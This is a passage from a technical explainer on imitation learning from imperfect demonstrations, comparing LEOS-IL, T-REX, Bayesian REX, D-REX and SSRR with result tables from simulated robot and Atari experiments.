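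The learner does have a record of who produced each step, which is useful. In the easier of two experiments, six demonstrators had expertise levels spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.9, and each supplied the same number of steps. A good step came from the most skilled demonstrator 30% of the time and from the least skilled 3% of the time. For a bad step, the figures were reversed. A program trained to predict the demonstrator from the step would therefore indirectly learn to tell good steps from bad ones.

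LEOS-IL makes this link explicit. Let x be the score of a step, the estimated probability that it is good, and let α_i be the expertise of demonstrator i. With equal amounts of data and the setting that Pan and colleagues use, the predicted probability that demonstrator i produced the step is proportional to

α_i x + (1 − α_i)(1 − x).

The program starts with random guesses for the expertise levels and trains the scores so that this formula predicts the demonstrators as well as possible. It then sets each demonstrator's expertise level to the share of their steps that score above 0.5, and repeats. Sometimes all the estimates collapse to nearly the same value, and the program restarts with new guesses.

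The formula stays the same if every α_i is replaced with 1 − α_i and every x with 1 − x, so the program can sort the steps into two groups, but the recordings don't show which group is good. Pan and colleagues solve this by asking an expert to check the labels of five steps, and the program swaps the groups if most of those labels are wrong. Checking one step instead of five worked about as well on the simulated Ant robot, where the final score fell from 6,085 to 5,434 in the easier experiment and from 5,932 to 5,810 in the harder one.

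In the harder experiment, expertise ranged only from 0.05 to 0.15, so 3,000 of the 30,000 recorded steps were good. The most skilled demonstrator took 25% of the good steps and 16% of the bad ones. Because this difference was small, the program made many mistakes. On the Walker2d robot, only 43% of the steps it labeled good were good. The program also overestimated the expertise levels, though it ranked the demonstrators correctly.

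LEOS-IL corrected much of this through practice. It uses the scores as a learned reward for reinforcement learning and keeps retraining them as the learner improves. The retraining treats the learner's own steps as bad, which lowers the scores of behavior that merely resembles the learner's early attempts. LEOS-IL then relabels the recorded steps, again choosing the highest-scoring ones as good. After this stage, 92% of the steps labeled good on Walker2d were correct. When Pan and colleagues left out the relabeling on Ant, the final score was 3,316 instead of 5,932. The practice took 3 million simulated steps, a hundred times the number recorded.

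The table shows the average scores in the harder experiment. The last column is the policy that supplied the good steps.

| Task | Average of the data | Clone | ILEED | LEOS-IL | Good policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,816 | 1,473 | 1,377 | 5,932 | 6,766 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,222 | 3,754 | 3,768 | 7,335 | 15,948 |
| Swimmer | 71 | 28 | 34 | 195 | 340 |
| Walker2d | 1,063 | 437 | 605 | 2,962 | 5,639 |

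LEOS-IL beat the average of the data on all four tasks, and by a wide margin on three. It also beat the most skilled demonstrator, if we estimate that demonstrator's score as 15% of the good policy's score plus 85% of the bad policy's, or about 2,091 on Ant and 5,818 on HalfCheetah. But it scored below the good policy on every task, and less than half as high on HalfCheetah.

LEOS-IL compared less well with its demonstrators in the easier experiment. It scored 8,751 on HalfCheetah, below the data's average of 9,989. By the same arithmetic, the demonstrator with 90% good steps would score about 6,216 on Ant, 310 on Swimmer, 5,130 on Walker2d and 14,756 on HalfCheetah, and LEOS-IL was below all four figures. It labeled more than 99.9% of steps correctly when sorting the recordings there, so poor labels don't explain the gap. Pan and colleagues prove that optimizing the scores recovers the good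 policy only under certain conditions. Otherwise, a learner can earn a high learned reward by repeating a few high-scoring actions.

The comparison with the methods that learn without practice is also less one-sided than the table suggests. On Swimmer in the easier experiment, ILEED averaged 17 over its last five saved versions, but its best version during training scored 345, more than LEOS-IL's 305. Finding that version required the true reward, but the result still suggests that the recordings held enough information for a very good clone and that the difficulty was knowing when to stop training.

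LEOS-IL itself had help beyond the five questions. To pick the highest-scoring steps, it must be given the fraction of the data to keep, and Pan and colleagues set this to the true fraction of good steps. On Ant in the harder experiment, keeping 15% instead of the correct 10% lowered the score from 5,932 to 3,663, and keeping 20% lowered it to 1,757. Keeping only 5% did almost no harm, so a user who doesn't know the fraction should guess low.

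### What the recordings must contain

The good steps in these experiments came from a policy that Pan and colleagues had already trained with the true reward, and the bad steps came from an early version of it. All six demonstrators used these two policies and differed only in how often they used each one. People also differ in style. If one operator always reaches for the mug from the left, a program can recognize that operator's steps without learning anything about skill. LEOS-IL avoids D-REX's assumption that adding noise makes behavior steadily worse, but it assumes instead that demonstrators differ only in how often they use good and bad policies.

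All of these methods need the right action to be in the data already. If every operator pauses over the mug in every attempt, the data contain no example of going straight to the box, so neither a vote nor an estimate of expertise can favor it. *Transcendence* likewise states that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

The learner must also be able to identify the right action. Low temperature favors the most common action, ILEED relies on how consistently skilled demonstrators agree on an action, and LEOS-IL uses which demonstrators tend to take it, along with an expert's answer to determine which group is good. If one operator in ten goes straight to the box and the rest pause out of habit, the pause is both more common and more consistent than the better action, but a person who watches one attempt of each kind can still see which was faster.

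## The view that ranked demonstrations reveal the goal behind them

Suppose an operator pauses over the mug in every attempt, but longer in some than in others. If the operator ranks the attempts with shorter pauses higher, a reward function that fits the ranking has to penalize pausing. A policy that maximizes this reward would not pause at all, even though every recorded attempt includes a pause.

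Brown and colleagues built T-REX on this reasoning in 2019, looking for a reward that explains the ranking instead of one that makes the demonstrations look near-optimal. They argue that a learner that works out the demonstrator's intentions "ought to be able to exceed the demonstrator's performance in principle". Syed and Schapire had proved a version of this in 2007 for a learner that knows which features of a task are good and which are bad.

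### When the learner knows which features are good

Like Abbeel and Ng, Syed and Schapire assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, but they also require that no weight be negative. A designer can meet this condition by defining each feature so that more of it is better, such as by counting time saved instead of time taken. The weights add up to 1, and the learner does not know their values.

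Syed and Schapire treat the problem as a game. The learner chooses a policy, and an adversary then chooses the weights that make this policy look as bad as possible next to the expert. The largest lead that the learner can guarantee is the value of the game:

v* = max over ψ, min over w, of [w · μ(ψ) − w · μ(expert)],

where w is the list of weights and μ is the list of average feature totals. The learner's choice ψ is a *mixed policy*, which picks one of several policies at random before each attempt and then follows it throughout.

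Suppose each attempt with the mug can last up to twenty seconds, and the two features are success and the fraction of the time left over. The operator from the earlier examples succeeds 75% of the time and takes 11 seconds on average, for totals of 0.75 and 0.45. The robot has two policies. A careful one always succeeds but takes 14 seconds, for totals of 1.00 and 0.30. A hasty one succeeds 70% of the time and takes 4 seconds, for totals of 0.70 and 0.80. The careful policy does worse than the operator if only speed matters, and the hasty one does worse if only success matters. But a robot that chooses between them with a fair coin averages 0.85 and 0.55. That is 0.10 above the operator on both features, so its lead is 0.10 whatever the weights are. No other mix guarantees more, so v* is 0.10. Under the scoring used earlier, the operator averages 1 point and the coin-tossing robot averages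 2.

The value v* is never negative. For any weights the adversary picks, the best policy for those weights does at least as well as the expert. Von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that the order in which the two sides choose does not change the value, so the learner can guarantee the same margin over the expert without seeing the weights first. If some policy beats the expert on every feature, v* is positive.

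Syed and Schapire's algorithm approximates the best mixed policy in rounds. It starts with equal weights and finds the best policy for them. It then compares that policy's feature totals with the expert's and shifts weight toward the features on which the policy did worst. After many rounds, it returns a random choice among all the policies it found. With enough rounds and enough recordings, the following holds with high probability:

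V(learner) ≥ V(expert) + v* − ε.

This is only a lower limit, so the learner could do much better than the expert. The theorem requires a lot of data. With three features and a discount of 0.9 per step, for example, returns range from −10 to 10, and bringing ε down to 1 with 95% confidence requires about 8,600 recorded attempts and 4,400 rounds.

Syed and Schapire tested the algorithm on a simulated three-lane highway, with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One expert drove fast and ignored other cars, colliding 1.1 times per second. Abbeel and Ng's method reproduced that rate, while Syed and Schapire's algorithm drove just as fast with 0.5 collisions per second. A second expert drove slowly and tried to hit cars, colliding 2.23 times per second. Abbeel and Ng's method also copied this behavior, but Syed and Schapire's algorithm drove at medium speed without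 collisions.

The algorithm also drove at medium speed without collisions when it had no expert to watch. The second expert's demonstrations therefore made no visible difference, and the improvement came from the designer's knowledge that speed is good and collisions are bad. Syed and Schapire advise designers who are unsure whether a feature is good to include both the feature and its negative. If a designer does this for every feature, v* falls to zero and the algorithm goes back to mimicking the expert.

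This approach needs someone to list the relevant features and say whether each one is good or bad. That is feasible for a toy highway but hard for a video game that the learner sees only as screen images. T-REX tries to learn both the features and their effect on the reward from ranked demonstrations.

### How T-REX turns a ranking into a reward

T-REX starts with a set of recordings ranked from worst to best. Each is a sequence of states, such as the positions and speeds of a robot's joints or the images on a game screen. A neural network r takes in a state and outputs a number, which is the learned reward for that state. The predicted return of an attempt τ is the sum of these numbers:

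R(τ) = Σ r(s), over the states s in τ.

The network trains on the Bradley-Terry penalty, added up over every pair in which attempt j ranks above attempt i:

loss = −Σ log [ e^R(τ_j) / (e^R(τ_i) + e^R(τ_j)) ].

The loss falls as the network gives better attempts higher totals than worse ones. The rankings don't identify which moments made an attempt better, so the network has to find some property of individual states whose sum over each attempt puts the attempts in the right order.

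For example, the robot's hand might move in 40 of 50 steps in the better attempt and in 20 of 50 in the worse one. The network might give a reward of w to each step with movement and zero to the others. With w = 0, both predicted returns are zero and the penalty is 0.693, the same as for a 50/50 prediction. With w = 0.1, the returns are 4 and 2 and the penalty drops to 0.127, so training raises w. An attempt in which the hand moves in all 50 steps would then have a predicted return of 5, higher than either recording, and reinforcement learning would push the policy toward such attempts. However, the network could just as easily reward anything else that is more common in the better attempt, whether or not the operator cares about it.

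Twelve recordings give only 66 pairs. T-REX gets thousands of training examples by cutting random snippets from the recordings and labeling each snippet with the rank of the attempt it came from. Some of these labels are wrong, since a good attempt can contain a bad stretch. For the simulated robots, Brown and colleagues used 5,000 pairs of snippets, each 50 steps long. For most of the Atari games, they used 6,000 pairs of snippets between 50 and 100 observations long, and the snippet from the better game never started earlier than the one from the worse game. This avoids comparing the opening of a good game with the late stages of a bad one, and it favors rewards that rise as the player makes progress. On Enduro, an agent trained with a reward learned from short snippets scored no points, so they used whole games with most of the frames removed.

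To reduce overfitting on the robot tasks, Brown and colleagues trained five networks on different random pairs. They divided each network's output by its standard deviation, because the loss doesn't fix the scale of the rewards, and averaged the results. They also added a standard penalty for large forces at the joints. A policy trained on that penalty alone did not move forward, so the goal of moving must have come from the ranking.

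The last step is ordinary reinforcement learning on the learned reward, which stays fixed. Brown and colleagues used *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a common algorithm that changes the policy in small steps, and trained for 50 million frames on each Atari game.

### What a person has to supply

T-REX doesn't use the demonstrator's actions, so a video of each attempt would be enough. It needs only a ranking of the attempts, not numerical scores. It also needs no human feedback while the learner trains, unlike the method of Christiano and colleagues, in which people judge clips throughout training.

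A partial ranking is also enough. Brown (2020) suggests in *Safe and Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a person could rate each attempt on a scale, or just note whether it was better or worse than the previous one. For twelve attempts, comparing each with the previous one takes eleven judgments, while comparing every pair takes 66.

Brown and colleagues compare T-REX with a 2018 method by Ibarz and colleagues, which starts from four to seven demonstrations and gathers about 3,400 comparisons during practice. Its demonstrations scored 38 times higher on average than T-REX's. Of the seven games with scores for both methods, T-REX did better on Breakout, Q\*bert and Seaquest, and worse on Beam Rider, Enduro, Hero and Pong. Overall, T-REX did about as well with much weaker demonstrations and far fewer judgments.

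In the main experiments, a program ranked the demonstrations by their true returns, so the rankings were perfect. When paid workers did the ranking, T-REX still beat the best demonstration on five of the eight Atari games.

### Crawling, hopping and walking

The first experiments used three simulated robots whose task was to move forward as fast as possible without falling. To get demonstrations of varying quality, Brown and colleagues trained a PPO agent on the true reward and saved its policy at regular intervals. Each saved policy produced one attempt of 1,000 steps. They then gave T-REX only the worst attempts, in stages that each included better attempts than the one before. For HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, the three stages contained the worst 9, 12 and 24 attempts.

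The table shows the distance each robot traveled. GAIL, which imitates the demonstrator, received the same attempts along with the demonstrator's actions. The last column shows the distance PPO achieved with the true reward.

| Robot and stage | Best demonstration | GAIL | T-REX | PPO with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah 1 | 12.5 | 7.4 | 46.9 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah 2 | 45.0 | 8.4 | 61.6 | 199.1 |
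| HalfCheetah 3 | 89.9 | 26.3 | 143.4 | 199.1 |
| Hopper 1 | 3.7 | 8.1 | 15.1 | 15.9 |
| Hopper 2 | 5.4 | 11.0 | 10.1 | 15.9 |
| Hopper 3 | 8.0 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 15.9 |
| Ant 1 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 4.9 | 182.2 |
| Ant 2 | 54.6 | 5.8 | 7.3 | 182.2 |

T-REX went farther than the best demonstration in seven of the eight settings. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, it nearly matched the policy trained on the true reward in two of the three stages.

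The HalfCheetah results show how much the demonstrations still shape what the learner does. In stage 1 the demonstrator crawled, and the T-REX policy crawled in much the same way but faster. The learner seems to have picked up from the ranking that faster is better, but not that running upright would be faster still. The policy learned to run nearly optimally only in stage 3, when the demonstrations included better gaits.

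T-REX did badly on Ant, a four-legged robot, with the better data of the second stage. The 40 demonstrations included one that traveled 54.6, but T-REX's policy traveled only 7.3. Even a clone trained without the demonstrator's actions reached 26.6. Brown and colleagues found that the learned reward tracked the true reward less closely for Ant than for the other robots.

### Eight Atari games

Each Atari game had 12 demonstrations, again from a partly trained PPO agent. The scores in the table are averages over 30 episodes from the best of three training runs, so they are somewhat generous, as are the D-REX scores. The clone learned from the same recordings, without the demonstrator's actions.

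| Game | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | Clone | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 686.0 | 1,332 | 568 | 3,335.7 |
| Breakout | 14.5 | 32 | 13 | 221.3 |
| Enduro | 39.8 | 84 | 8 | 586.8 |
| Hero | 6,742.0 | 13,235 | 2,167 | 0 |
| Pong | −15.6 | −6 | −21 | −2.0 |
| Q\*bert | 627 | 800 | 150 | 32,345.8 |
| Seaquest | 373.3 | 600 | 0 | 747.3 |
| Space Invaders | 332.9 | 600 | 88 | 1,032.5 |

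T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games, scoring about seven times as much on Breakout and Enduro but only 25% more on Seaquest. The huge score on Q\*bert is weak evidence that the ranking revealed the goal, because the policy found a repeatable trick that no demonstration contained.

The demonstrations left much room for improvement. On Beam Rider, the best one scored 1,332, while the best demonstration available to Ibarz and colleagues scored 19,844. T-REX scored well above a weak player but did not come close to a strong one.

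Brown and colleagues also looked at which screens the networks rated highest and lowest. On Space Invaders, the highest-rated screen showed every alien destroyed, which none of T-REX's demonstrations had achieved. On Beam Rider, the network gave its highest reward to a screen showing the player destroying an enemy ship and its lowest to one showing an enemy shot hitting the player. The networks appear to have learned much of each game's goal without access to the score.

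Hero is the clear failure, where the learned policy scored zero and the best demonstration scored 13,235. The player must find a way through a maze while blowing up walls, rescuing people and destroying enemies. Brown and colleagues attribute the failure to the game's complexity and a learned reward that did not fit better play. They found the network's highest-rated screen hard to interpret.

### Novice human players

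A half-trained program is an unusual kind of flawed demonstrator, so Brown and colleagues also tested T-REX on recordings of people. For each of five Atari games, they selected 12 novice recordings with different scores from the Atari Grand Challenge, a public collection of human play. They ranked the recordings by score, so this experiment tests human demonstrations but not human judgment.

| Game | Average human demonstration | Best human demonstration | T-REX |
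|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 1,275.0 | 2,600 | 0.0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 818.3 | 1,360 | 550.7 |
| Q\*bert | 439.6 | 875 | 6,869.2 |
| Space Invaders | 290.0 | 470 | 1,092.0 |
| Video Pinball | 2,864.3 | 4,210 | 20,000.2 |

T-REX beat the best human demonstration in three games but scored below the average demonstration in the other two, Montezuma's Revenge and Ms. Pac-Man. Like Hero, these games involve finding a way through a maze while balancing several objectives, such as collecting objects and avoiding enemies. In such games, a state can be valuable because of what it makes possible later, and a reward that scores one screen at a time may miss this.

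The Space Invaders result is the most convincing of the three successes. T-REX scored about the same learning from human games (1,092) as from the program's games (1,032), even though the best human demonstration was weaker than the program's best.

### One ranking, many rewards

T-REX learns a single reward function, although others may fit the ranking about as well. Some of its developers addressed this the following year in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020), which used the same 12 demonstrations for each of five games. The method, Bayesian REX, first trains a network to describe each screen with 64 numbers. Unlike T-REX, it uses the demonstrator's actions in this training. It then draws 200,000 sets of weights for the 64 numbers, favoring sets that make the observed ranking likely under the Bradley-Terry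 model.

The team then trained one policy on the average of the sampled rewards and another on the single most likely one.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | Bayesian REX, average reward | Bayesian REX, most likely reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,335.7 | 5,504.7 | 5,870.3 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221.3 | 390.7 | 393.1 |
| Enduro | 84 | 586.8 | 487.7 | 135.0 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747.3 | 734.7 | 606.0 |
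| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,032.5 | 1,118.8 | 961.3 |

Both versions beat the best demonstration in all five games, which supports the original claim. But with the same ranking, the Enduro score was 488 under one reward and 135 under the other, so a learner's success can depend heavily on which of the rewards that fit the ranking it optimizes.

The 2020 paper also gives an example of a learned reward that favors the wrong behavior. Better games of Beam Rider tended to last longer, and the researchers suspected that the learned reward gave a small bonus for every step. They tested a policy that never acts, which scored zero but lasted almost 100,000 steps, until the emulator cut the game off. Its average predicted return was 102.5, compared with 57.6 for a trained policy that scored 2,587. However, the idle policy's predicted returns varied widely across the sampled rewards, and their fifth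 percentile was −1,557, compared with 31.5 for the trained policy. A user who looked at the spread of predictions as well as the average could have spotted the problem.

In small grid worlds, a standard Bayesian form of inverse reinforcement learning did significantly better than Bayesian REX when there were more than five optimal demonstrations. When all the demonstrations were flawed, Bayesian REX always did significantly better. Rankings therefore help most when the demonstrator is poor, the case T-REX was designed for.

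### Later use and objections

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026), Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues note that the theory behind ranking methods guarantees that the learner will outperform the demonstrator, but not that it will recover the true goal. They construct cases where a T-REX-style estimate is always wrong by at least a fixed amount, while their own method can get as close to the true goal as desired from the same demonstrators. Their method replaces the ranking with a stated limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible return. People may find that limit harder to supply than a ranking, but a ranking doesn't help when two demonstrators are equally good overall and specialize in different tasks, because neither ranks above the other.

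Other critics object to the learned reward itself. Pan and colleagues note that T-REX keeps its learned reward fixed during practice, so the learner can reach states that are absent from the demonstrations. Shah and colleagues see any single learned reward as a bottleneck. Their method compares the learner with each demonstration on several measures of cost, such as how far a lunar lander lands from its target, and trains the policy directly on the shortfall. This is closer to Syed and Schapire's approach than to T-REX because it assumes that lower is always better on each measure, although the measures can be learned rather than chosen by a designer.

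Other researchers have kept the reward and changed how the policy learns from it. *TROFI* (Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2025) comes from the video game company Electronic Arts, where recordings of play are plentiful but a formula for good play is hard to write. It fits a T-REX reward to ranked attempts, uses that reward to score a fixed collection of recordings, and trains a policy on the collection without any practice. Across twelve collections of simulated robot movement and one from a 3D game, its total score was 1,051.9, compared with 1,026.4 for the same training on the true reward and 616.4 for cloning.

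The apparent win over the true reward comes from reporting, for each robot collection, the best score among four versions, which ranked 100%, 50%, 10% or 5% of the attempts. A user without the true reward could not pick the best version this way. When we add up each version's scores over the twelve robot collections, the totals run from 960 to 987, compared with 992 for the true reward and 583 for cloning. This is still a strong result for rankings, and even the version that ranked 5% of the attempts totaled 963. As in the original T-REX experiments, a program produced the rankings from the true returns.

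T-REX is also used outside games and simulated robots. *A Context Engineering Framework for Improving Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) uses it to learn rewards for business software agents, because T-REX can learn from poor attempts as well as good ones when data are scarce.

A common complaint about learning from rankings is the human effort it takes. *SPLASH!* (2025) reports that these methods often need many hours of human ranking to work well, and that long tasks are especially hard to judge. If one recording shows a robot opening a cupboard and another shows it washing a cup, a person may have no basis for calling either one better.

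*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) avoids that cost by having a program make the comparisons. It trains one reward model on more than a million recordings, most of them from 21 types of robots. The program pairs a successful attempt with either a failed attempt at the same task or a copy of the successful one with part of the video reversed, and labels the original successful attempt as better. These comparisons supplement training in which the model estimates how far along the task is in each frame of a successful attempt. Liang and colleagues cut every clip to the same number of frames so that the model can't treat length as a sign of quality, the mistake that made the idle Beam Rider policy look good.

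## The view that rankings can be made without a judge

A program can rank attempts without knowing how good any of them are if it has a reliable way to make behavior worse. Suppose someone jogs the operator's elbow at random as they move the mug. An attempt with fifty jogs should usually go worse than one with five, so the attempts can be ranked by the number of jogs without anyone watching them. Brown and colleagues used this idea in D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation), replacing the operator with a clone and the jogs with random actions.

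### How D-REX makes its ranking

D-REX first trains a clone on the demonstrations, so unlike T-REX it needs the demonstrator's actions. It then runs the clone many times at different *noise levels*. At noise level ε, the clone takes a random action with probability ε at each step and otherwise follows its own policy. At ε = 0.25, about 250 actions in a 1,000-step run are random, and at ε = 1 they all are.

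The program labels every run at a lower noise level as better than every run at a higher one, and treats runs at the same level as equal. For the simulated robots, Brown and colleagues made five runs at each of 20 noise levels from 0% to 95%. For the Atari games, they made 20 runs at each of five levels: 2%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. The 100 Atari runs yield 4,000 ranked pairs, compared with the 66 that T-REX gets from twelve demonstrations.

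From here D-REX follows T-REX. It fits a reward to pairs of snippets, using 40,000 pairs for each Atari game, and then optimizes a policy for that reward with PPO. PPO runs for 1 million steps on the robots and 50 million frames on each game.

If the robot's hand is near the mug for most of a low-noise run but little of a high-noise one, the network learns to reward being near the mug. If the table is brown at every noise level, its color can't help predict the labels, so training doesn't push the network to reward it. Earlier researchers had also compared demonstrations with random behavior, but they used a single noise level and hand-chosen reward features.

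### What has to be true for this to work

D-REX assumes that the clone performs clearly better than random behavior, and that its average performance falls as the noise rises. Brown and colleagues checked both assumptions on two simulated robots and seven Atari games by measuring the clone's true return at each noise level. With little noise, the clones scored about as well as the demonstrators on average. As the noise rose, their scores fell almost steadily to the level of random play.

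A short calculation supports the second assumption. Suppose each state has one right action among very many, and the clone picks it with probability β. With noise level ε, the chance of a wrong action at any step is about

1 − β(1 − ε).

A clone that picks the wrong action 40% of the time without noise will do so 55% of the time at a noise level of 25%, 70% at 50% and nearly 100% at full noise. Over a long run, the number of wrong actions will be close to its average, so noisier runs will almost always contain more of them.

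The calculation is weaker evidence about scores than the measurements are. To get from wrong actions to lost reward, Brown and colleagues use an upper bound on the lost reward, like the one Ross and Bagnell proved for cloning. That bound rises with the noise, but the actual loss could stay flat or even fall.

The Atari experiments also contain an exception, in which a clone with 2% noise can play better than one with none. A clone that always takes its most likely action often gets stuck. In Breakout, for example, the player has to release a new ball after losing one, and the clone may never press the button. A few random presses fix this, which is why the lowest noise level for Atari was 2%.

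Another adjustment brought back a little human judgment. For each game, Brown and colleagues recorded four runs of 500 steps in which the player did nothing, and ranked them below everything else. Without these runs, the learned reward function often gave a small reward for staying alive, and some policies stayed on the start screen and collected it. The researchers acknowledge that this ranking puts some knowledge of the task into the reward, and that doing nothing might be the best choice in an extremely risky task.

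### Nine tasks

D-REX learned from the same recordings as the clones in the earlier table, with one recording for each robot and ten for each Atari game. Each score is the average of 20 attempts from the best of three training runs.

| Task | Best demonstration | D-REX | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,167.9 | 2,072.0 | 1,574.2 |
| HalfCheetah | 187.7 | 972.9 | 96.1 |
| Beam Rider | 2,216.0 | 7,220.0 | 2,221.9 |
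| Breakout | 59.0 | 94.7 | 16.5 |
| Enduro | 134.0 | 247.9 | 88.4 |
| Pong | 14.0 | −9.5 | 9.8 |
| Q\*bert | 850.0 | 22,543.8 | 7,434.1 |
| Seaquest | 720.0 | 801.0 | 4.4 |
| Space Invaders | 930.0 | 1,122.5 | 501.2 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration on eight of the nine tasks. HalfCheetah is the most impressive result. The ranked runs there came from a clone that scored −116, much worse than the demonstrator, yet the final policy scored five times as much as the demonstration.

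The Hopper result is much less certain. The standard deviation of 1,574 is larger than the 904-point lead over the best demonstration, so many attempts must have gone badly. GAIL also did better. On Q\*bert, the policy exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points, much as T-REX's policy did. On Pong, D-REX scored below the average demonstration, the clone and even a policy that earned a fixed reward for every step it survived.

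The Atari gains don't depend on a few lucky playthroughs. Brown and colleagues also list the worst score in each set. On Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Q\*bert and Seaquest, D-REX's worst playthrough scored higher than the best demonstration. On Space Invaders its worst score was 575, well below the best demonstration but above the demonstrator's worst of 190.

D-REX's best demonstration was better than T-REX's on all seven games they share, but T-REX's learned policy scored higher on Breakout (221 against 95), Enduro, Pong and Q\*bert. Twelve attempts in their true order may therefore be more useful for learning than thousands of pairs ranked by noise level. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two experiments used different demonstrators and reported only the best of three training runs.

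### Ranking attempts by when they happened

The T-REX experiments included another way to get a ranking without a judge. People usually improve with practice, so later attempts at a task tend to be better than earlier ones. Brown and colleagues ranked the robot recordings they had used for T-REX by when the PPO agent produced them during training, instead of by their true returns. The table shows the distance each policy traveled.

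| Robot and stage | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, time order |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah 1 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 51.4 |
| HalfCheetah 2 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 54.9 |
| HalfCheetah 3 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 154.7 |
| Hopper 1 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 10.7 |
| Hopper 2 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 11.4 |
| Hopper 3 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 11.2 |
| Ant 1 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Ant 2 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 1.3 |

The time order did better than the true ranking in four settings and worse in the other four. It beat the best demonstration everywhere except the second stage of Ant, where the true ranking did not beat it either. Its results varied more in some settings, such as the third stage of HalfCheetah, where the standard deviation was 57 with the time order and 4 with the true ranking.

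This ranking takes little effort to make, but it still depended on the true reward. The PPO agent improved because the researchers trained it on the true reward, so the order of its attempts carried information about that reward. They also used the true returns to decide which recordings went into each stage. Similarly, practice helps a person learning to move the mug if they can tell a good attempt from a bad one, so ranking their attempts by date relies on that judgment. The ranking would also be misleading if the person got tired or picked up a bad habit.

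### Fitting how fast performance falls

D-REX uses only the order of the noise levels. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, argue that this throws away useful information. They consider three runs with low, middle and high noise, and hold the learned returns of the low-noise and high-noise runs fixed. Raising the middle run's return worsens the fit of its comparison with the low-noise run, which it should lose, and improves the fit of its comparison with the high-noise run, which it should win. The two effects balance when its return is halfway between the others. If the low-noise run has a learned return of 10 and the high-noise run has 0, the middle run gets 5, whether its noise level was 50% or 1%.

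The proof treats the three returns as numbers that the program can set freely. In D-REX, a network computes each return from individual states. A run with 1% noise passes through nearly the same states as a run with none, so the network could hardly give the two runs very different returns. For the robots, D-REX also discarded pairs whose noise levels differed by less than 30 percentage points. The objection still applies to larger differences, because a clone might lose most of its skill between 20% and 40% noise and very little after that.

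Chen and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to well-trained policies for five Atari games and five simulated robots. In most cases performance followed an S-shaped curve, staying high at first, then dropping quickly and leveling off. A sigmoid function with four parameters explained 99.6% of the variation on average, while the pattern implied by D-REX's loss explained 81.2%. The Atari curves had only five noise levels each, and a curve with four parameters can pass close to almost any five points that fall steadily. The robot curves are better evidence because they had 20 levels.

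Their method, SSRR, uses this curve in place of a ranking:

1. It runs *adversarial inverse reinforcement learning* (AIRL) on the demonstrations. AIRL trains a reward to score the demonstrations above the learner's behavior while training the learner to earn that reward. The result is a rough reward and a policy that imitates the demonstrator.
2. It adds noise to this policy at many levels and scores the runs with the rough reward.
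3. It fits a sigmoid to those scores, which smooths out errors in the rough reward.
4. It trains a new reward whose total over each run matches the curve's value at that run's noise level, and then optimizes a policy for the new reward.

Chen and colleagues found that AIRL's reward is unreliable on states its learner doesn't visit, so they also developed Noisy-AIRL, which adds noise to the learner during the first step. They tested each way of producing noisy runs with both D-REX's loss and their own. The table gives the correlation between learned and true returns, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

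| Source of the noisy runs | Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | D-REX | 0.845 | −0.023 | 0.621 |
| Clone | SSRR | 0.883 | −0.050 | 0.649 |
| AIRL | D-REX | 0.895 | 0.797 | 0.335 |
| AIRL | SSRR | 0.917 | 0.813 | 0.615 |
| Noisy-AIRL | D-REX | 0.860 | 0.880 | 0.199 |
| Noisy-AIRL | SSRR | 0.941 | 0.940 | 0.970 |

The curve explains only part of SSRR's advantage. On Hopper, both methods failed with runs from a clone and did well with runs from AIRL, so the quality of the starting policy mattered far more than the loss. On HalfCheetah, every combination did fairly well. The curve made a large difference on Ant, where D-REX's correlation was 0.199 and SSRR's was 0.970 on the same Noisy-AIRL runs.

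The policies trained on these rewards differed more. On HalfCheetah, SSRR scored 2,853 and D-REX 1,619, while the single demonstration scored 1,085. On Hopper, SSRR scored 3,298 and D-REX 1,574, while the best demonstration scored 1,253. On Ant, the scores were 3,944 and 2,185, and the best demonstration scored 1,202. For both methods, Chen and colleagues trained the policy on whichever of five learned rewards correlated best with the true one, which a user without the true reward couldn't do. Even so, D-REX beat the best demonstration on all three robots in tests run by a rival group.

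The same team taught a real robot arm a topspin stroke in table tennis from five deliberately mediocre demonstrations, which they gave by moving the arm by hand. They couldn't replace the arm's speed commands with random ones, so they added between zero and eight random disturbances to each stroke, and the strokes got clearly worse as the number grew. The final policy returned the ball 32% faster than the demonstrations, and the ball's downward acceleration, a sign of topspin, was 14% higher. Both figures come from ten successful strokes. The policy succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 20% for an AIRL policy.

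*SPLASH!* objects that SSRR's AIRL step takes a lot of computation and tends to do badly on tasks with complex inputs, such as Atari screens, and that fixing the curve's shape in advance may bias the result. Chen and colleagues trained SSRR policies only for three simulated robots and the table-tennis arm, so their results don't show how well SSRR works on tasks with screen inputs.

### Weakening the learner instead of disturbing it

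In a follow-up, *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021) criticize the noise itself. Its effect depends on when it occurs. Random actions do little harm while a robot stands idle for two seconds, but the same actions in the middle of a maneuver could ruin the attempt. Noise also can't produce behavior much worse than random. A robot cheetah that moves at random stays roughly where it is, but one that runs backward does worse, and a reward fitted to noisy runs is never trained on that case.

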